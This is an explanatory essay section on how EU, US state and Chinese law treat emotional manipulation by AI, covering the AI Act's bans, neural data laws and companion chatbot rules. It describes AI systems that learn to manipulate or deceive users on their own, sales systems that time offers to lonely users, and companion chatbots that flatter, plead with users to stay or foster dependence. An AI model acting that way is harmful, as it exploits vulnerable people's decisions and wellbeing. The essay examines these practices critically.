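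### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the broadest binding ban on manipulation by AI. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based. Article 5 bans practices that the EU considers unacceptable, and a company that engages in one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerabilities and on emotion recognition at work have applied since 2 February 2025.

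The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has several conditions, and a system breaks it only if it meets all of them. In slightly simpler words:

1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. people therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made;
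4. that decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these conditions. They don't bind the courts, but regulators and companies will probably follow them until a court disagrees.

The word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation suggests that someone must intend the manipulation, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even when nobody does. Elizalde Carranza explains in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* that the effect is what counts, because some systems can learn to manipulate or deceive by themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, but European law does not require it. A company whose sales software learned to exploit sad users therefore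 can't defend itself by saying that nobody intended this.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation. The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, but says that exploiting it may still fall under the ban on manipulation.

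The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed some of the Act's other duties but kept the existing bans and added two more. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new bans as covering sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December 2026 and have little to do with emotional influence.

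### Version B under Article 5

In version B, Ana doesn't get the offer until she seems lonely. This example uses the earlier invented acceptance rates, 2% at random times and 5% when users are lonely, and assumes the product costs $50.

1. Technique. Ana hears the offer, so it isn't subliminal in the usual sense, and every word of it may be true. But the company has chosen the moment because she is easier to sell to, and has not told her. Elizalde Carranza takes "purposefully manipulative" to cover influence that damages people's capacity to govern themselves, and gives text tailored to manipulate a particular person as an example. Timing tailored to her mood seems close enough, so a regulator could probably establish this condition.
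2. Distortion. The influence has to go beyond lawful persuasion, and ordinary advertising is lawful. The rise from 2% to 5% shows that the timing works, but not that lonely users decide badly. Evidence that these buyers return the product unusually often would make the case much stronger.
3. A different decision. Of every five sales to lonely users, about three would not have happened at a random time. Nobody can tell which three, but on Elizalde Carranza's account of the guidelines, nobody has to. It is enough that the system is capable of undermining informed decisions.
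4. Significant harm. Ana loses $50 that she can afford. That is very unlikely to count. A month's wages might, and so might a small purchase repeated every lonely evening for a year, because the guidelines take account of cumulative effects and of how vulnerable the person is.

The ordinary form of version B therefore probably doesn't break Article 5(1)(a), even if it meets the other conditions. The company is most likely to stay within the law if it exploits each person only slightly, even if it does this to many people.

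A regulator might reply that the Act also covers harm to groups. If the company makes a million such offers, the timing produces 30,000 extra sales worth $1.5 million. The number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but it isn't settled whether thousands of trivial losses can add up to significant harm.

The threshold also leaves out wrongs that do no harm, such as manipulating Ana into buying something she turns out to like. In version D, a current lifts her mood without her consent. Elizalde Carranza thinks brain stimulation fits best under subliminal techniques, since it works below awareness and bypasses the senses. But if Ana spends the evening cheerfully watching television, she has made no harmful decision and the ban doesn't apply. The ban protects people's decisions and their consequences, while a right to mental integrity would protect the state of mind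 itself.

Older consumer law covers some of this. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive selling, and one factor in judging it is whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the customer's judgment. A practice can break this rule without causing significant harm, as long as it is likely to make an average consumer, or an average member of the group it targets, buy something they otherwise would not. Ana's one lonely evening may not be grave enough. The directive may help more with version C, because it also counts onerous barriers that a trader imposes on customers who want to end a contract, and a threat to erase someone's history looks very much like such a barrier.

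### Rules on reading emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the ban on manipulation, this ban applies even if the AI causes no harm. Workers and students would find it hard to refuse monitoring by employers and schools that have power over them, and the science behind emotion recognition is weak.

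The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions, such as sadness and anger, from physical states, such as pain and fatigue, which the ban does not cover. A train company that uses headsets to check whether drivers are falling asleep is therefore outside the ban, even without the exception for safety. An advertising agency that uses them to measure whether its copywriters are bored is almost certainly breaking it. Attention is harder to classify because it is not clearly an emotion or a physical state, and an agency that wanted to keep its headsets would probably say they measure attention.

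The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour such as a face, a voice or a pulse. The definition excludes software that infers a mood only from the content of typed messages. This distinction is odd because the law regulates facial software more strictly than text analysis, even though a language model analysing people's words did better than facial software in the robot trial described earlier.

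Outside work and school, emotion recognition is legal in the EU, but Article 50 of the AI Act requires operators to inform the people exposed to it. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which adds duties such as risk management and human oversight. The July amendments postponed these high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

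Until then, disclosure is the Act's main protection for Ana against earbuds that read her voice, but it is weak. The company has to tell her that the system is operating, which is different from telling her that it decides when she gets sales offers. The experiments on warnings suggest that such a vague notice does little.

Data protection law also puts some limits on what the company may do with Ana's mood record. Uğuz (2025), in *To Regulate or to Be Regulated*, argues that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation leaves a gap. It applies only to personal data, and its strictest rules cover only special categories, such as health, which don't always include data about emotions. Ana's mood record is personal data because it is attached to her account, but the strictest rules might not cover it, since a record of ordinary loneliness isn't obviously a health record.

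### Neural data

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and information from it.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records brain signals through the scalp. He complained that the company kept his recordings and that he couldn't access them without paying for a better licence. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it removed users' identities from recordings before using them for research. The court sided with Girardi, ruling that research required consent separate from his agreement to use the product. It ordered Emotiv to delete his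 data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

The ruling treats consent much as medical ethics does, as agreement to a particular use. The case concerned stored recordings, and nobody claimed that the headset had influenced Girardi, so the ruling does not settle how a court would apply the amendment to a device that changes how its user feels.

In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for adaptive devices:

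- Colorado classes neural data as sensitive, which generally means that companies need consent, but on a plain reading only if they use the data to identify someone. A headset that uses brain signals to estimate its owner's mood may fall outside the definition.
- California covers measurements of the brain and of nerves elsewhere in the body. It excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, and it lets people limit certain uses instead of requiring companies to ask first.
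- Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm would not count.

Suppose one pair of earbuds infers from Ana's brain signals that she is lonely, and another infers it from her voice. California's rules on neural data would cover only the first pair, although a seller could exploit either inference in the same way. A law that protects only the source of an inference does little to limit what a company does with it. Neural data may still deserve special protection, because people can't easily control their brain signals and a recording may later yield information that nobody can extract today.

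### Companion chatbots

The newest laws regulate how chatbots behave towards the people who confide in them. California's first such law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

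SB 243 doesn't mention manipulation, though earlier drafts did. The California State Assembly's analysis of one version describes a duty to take reasonable steps against manipulative strategies for maximising engagement, and a draft also covered rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed these provisions before the bill passed. Another analysis for the California Legislature had warned that tactics for drawing people back can amount to emotional manipulation when the user is lonely or isolated.

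Some of them returned in 2026, for children only. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. Colin Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

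- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return often;
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions;
- asking for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going;
- claiming to understand her because of a special relationship;
- encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support;
- praising her out of all proportion.

Operators may not use personal information from a child's conversations to target advertising at her, which would rule out much of version B if Ana were 15. By default, a companion must not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send notifications, and a child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Independent auditors will check compliance.

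None of this is fully in force yet. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties begin on 1 July. The law also repeals SB 243's duties towards minors. Read literally, it leaves six months in which SB 243's break reminders are no longer compulsory and the new limits haven't started.

New York has two chatbot laws. One, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reports that it requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer those users to a crisis centre, and remind all users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the other, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars companies from offering minors twelve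 features, including flattery, emotional appeals, suggestions that the chatbot has feelings or a personal relationship with the user, and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

One item on New York's list bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A state-adaptive chatbot can therefore respond to a child's current state but can't build a lasting model of her feelings.

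In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of its 2026 rules on human-like AI services. The draft covered adults as well as children and barred providers from designing services to create emotional dependence or replace human contact. It also required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to step in when they found extreme distress or addiction. Services would have to send users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and let them leave as soon as they asked.

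The Chinese draft therefore made emotional monitoring compulsory, while New York's law restricts what a chatbot may ask or remember about feelings. But a provider that must look for dependence could also exploit it, and a chatbot that isn't allowed to remember what a child told it yesterday can't notice that she has been getting worse all week. California's limit on memory makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe. New York's has no such exception, although the state's earlier duty to detect suicidal thoughts still applies.

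### Could the restrictions hurt lonely users?

Companion chatbots comfort people, as even supporters of regulation accept. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that they can offer support before discussing the harms. If a lonely teenager finds some relief in talking to one, a law that makes it less warm, limits its memory and makes it unavailable after two hours takes away some of that relief.

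The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, raised a similar objection to New York's bill. CCIA (2026) argued that the bill's broad limits on emotional expression and personalisation would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing tools and special education software that uses emotion to motivate pupils. It also warned that minors might move to foreign or underground services that follow no rules. The association has an interest in the outcome, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a researcher without one, shares part of its concern. Marc Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes her asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

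No experiment has compared lonely teenagers whose chatbots follow these rules with others whose chatbots don't. The month-long ChatGPT trial studied adults and found only small average effects on loneliness in either direction. So the evidence doesn't settle the matter for either side, and the drawbacks of each rule have to be judged separately.

A companion chatbot can be kind to a lonely child without pleading with her, pretending to suffer or telling her she must buy something to save their friendship, so bans on these tactics take very little away from her. California's law restricts encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support, but the chatbot can still listen when she is sad and suggest that she talk to someone else too.

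Time limits and bans on memory have greater drawbacks, especially for children without supportive parents. In California, nobody can relax the default limits unless a parent has linked an account to the child's. A teenager can therefore get more time if she has attentive parents who think it does her good, but not if her parents are absent or are the reason she is unhappy. Teenagers without that support may be the most at risk of dependence, so the strict limit could still be right for them, but legislators should find out what they do after reaching the two-hour limit.

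New York's ban on chatbots asking unprompted questions about feelings has a similar problem. A chatbot can respond if a child writes that she is miserable, but if she only hints at it, the chatbot may have to keep helping with her homework. A decent teacher would ask whether she was all right.

Few of these limits apply to adults in either state. That respects adults' right to choose their own company, but a lonely adult in California or New York has no specific protection against a companion that pleads with her to stay, and would have to rely on general consumer law. Marc Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Congress has done little to regulate AI, and President Trump has warned states not to do so themselves.

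### What the laws count as manipulation

The laws differ about manipulation almost as much as the philosophers do.

| Rule | What it targets | Does it require intent? | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Techniques that impair informed decisions | No | Yes, significant harm must be at least likely |
| EU consumer law on aggressive selling | Pressure or exploitation that leads people to buy | The trader must know of the misfortune it exploits | No |
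| California's SB 1119 | Listed behaviours towards children | No | Only if a family sues |
| New York's S9051B | Listed features and outputs for minors | No | No |
| China's draft rules | Dependence as a design goal, and emotional manipulation | Partly | No |

The EU's approach is closest to the idea that manipulation undermines a person's ability to decide. It fits that idea well, but it is hard to enforce because a regulator has to show how a system affects people's decisions, which Carroll and colleagues explain is difficult to measure.

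New York mostly regulates what a chatbot produces, so an inspector can look for flattery in a transcript without working out what anyone intended or how the child reacted. But influence doesn't depend much on recognisable phrases. New York's law would cover "Please don't go, I need you" but might well not cover a hint that the companion has one more thing to say, which worked better in the experiment on goodbyes. California's ban on discouraging breaks is more likely to cover both, because it is defined by what the message does to the child.

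SB 1119 also contains the definition closest to a general principle. It defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". This definition requires neither intent nor harm. If it applied to adults' purchases, it could cover version B whether the price was $50 or $5,000. But courts would have to decide how much impairment is substantial, and a company could reasonably complain that it couldn't know the answer in advance.

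Legislators would probably do best to ban the few tactics that have no honest use, such as an AI companion's false claim that it will suffer, and judge all others by their effects. They could also lower the EU's threshold when a company has used an estimate of someone's emotional state to time or word a sales offer. Such a company would have chosen its method knowing whom it would affect, so it would have less reason to complain that the rule was unpredictable.

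### The dispute over neurorights

Some scientists and legal scholars think existing human rights can't protect the mind against neurotechnology. Ienca and Andorno's 2017 proposal included mental privacy as well as cognitive liberty. A group led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste called for similar protections that year. People now call such proposals neurorights.

Supporters of neurorights point out that lawmakers wrote the main human rights treaties when nobody could record or alter brain activity outside a laboratory. Animal experiments show where the technology might lead. Elizalde Carranza describes one in which researchers activated the brain patterns that a particular image normally produced in mice, and the mice drank as if they had seen it. Another used ultrasound, without surgery, to influence which of two targets monkeys chose. If such control became possible in people, supporters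 argue, courts would need a right that plainly covered it. Under general principles, a victim would have to persuade a judge that an old right extends to a new device, and might lose. Chile's amendment gave its Supreme Court an explicit basis for ruling against Emotiv within two years.

Opponents of neurorights answer that existing rights already protect the mind. They argue that privacy covers brain recordings as it covers letters and medical files, freedom of thought covers attempts to control what people think, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees mental integrity. Adding new rights for each new technology could weaken the existing ones by implying that they didn't protect the mind before. According to Elizalde Carranza, an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council and the European Parliament's research service have both found no evident need for neurorights, and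 the Neurorights Foundation has removed the call for new human rights from its website.

Elizalde Carranza adds that the AI Act may make them unnecessary in practice. Most modern neurotechnology relies on AI, so rules for AI systems indirectly govern what brain devices may do. The Act's preamble mentions brain-computer interfaces as a possible means of subliminal manipulation.

The Act covers less than that argument claims. It excludes all military uses. Devices that follow fixed rules, without learning or inference, don't count as AI systems, so the Act wouldn't cover a simple stimulator with a timer. The ban on manipulation covers stimulation only when significant harm is likely, and it is unclear how far it covers devices that only read the brain. Some scholars think it leaves them out because reading doesn't change behaviour. Yet the Commission's guidelines give the example of a game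 whose headset covertly trains a player's brain to reveal bank details. The Act also exempts lawful medical treatment, and Elizalde Carranza reports that it is unclear whether this includes forced treatment.

Closing most of these gaps doesn't require a new human right. A consumer law could forbid companies to stimulate anyone's brain without specific consent, even if no harm follows, and a privacy law could protect estimates of a person's mood whatever sensor they came from. A right would help most against governments, which can rewrite ordinary laws and exempt themselves from them, as the AI Act's exclusion of military uses illustrates. A court could build such a right on Europe's existing guarantee of mental integrity. Countries without that guarantee have a stronger reason to follow Chile, though they would do better to protect the mind against every kind of serious interference than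 to single out the brain. A right limited to the brain could cover Ana's earbuds in version D but not a chatbot that talked her out of her friendships, even though the chatbot is the more common danger.
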